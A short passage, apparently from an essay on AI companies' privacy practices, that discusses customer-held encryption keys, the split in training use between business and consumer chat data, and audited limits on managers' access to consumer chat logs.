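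Customers who hold the only encryption keys are better protected if a company changes its mind. The company might refuse to serve them on the same terms next year, but it would have no copy of the keys to read what they sent this year.

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these arrangements for businesses. King and colleagues had already found a similar divide in 2025, when companies usually excluded business customers' data from training but included consumers' chats by default. Someone who uses a free chatbot to talk about her marriage has no cloud account to store the logs in and no security team to manage the keys. The company could still block its own managers' access to the logs and let an outside auditor verify the block. This would barely inconvenience the engineers in case A but would ruin the managers' plan in case C.
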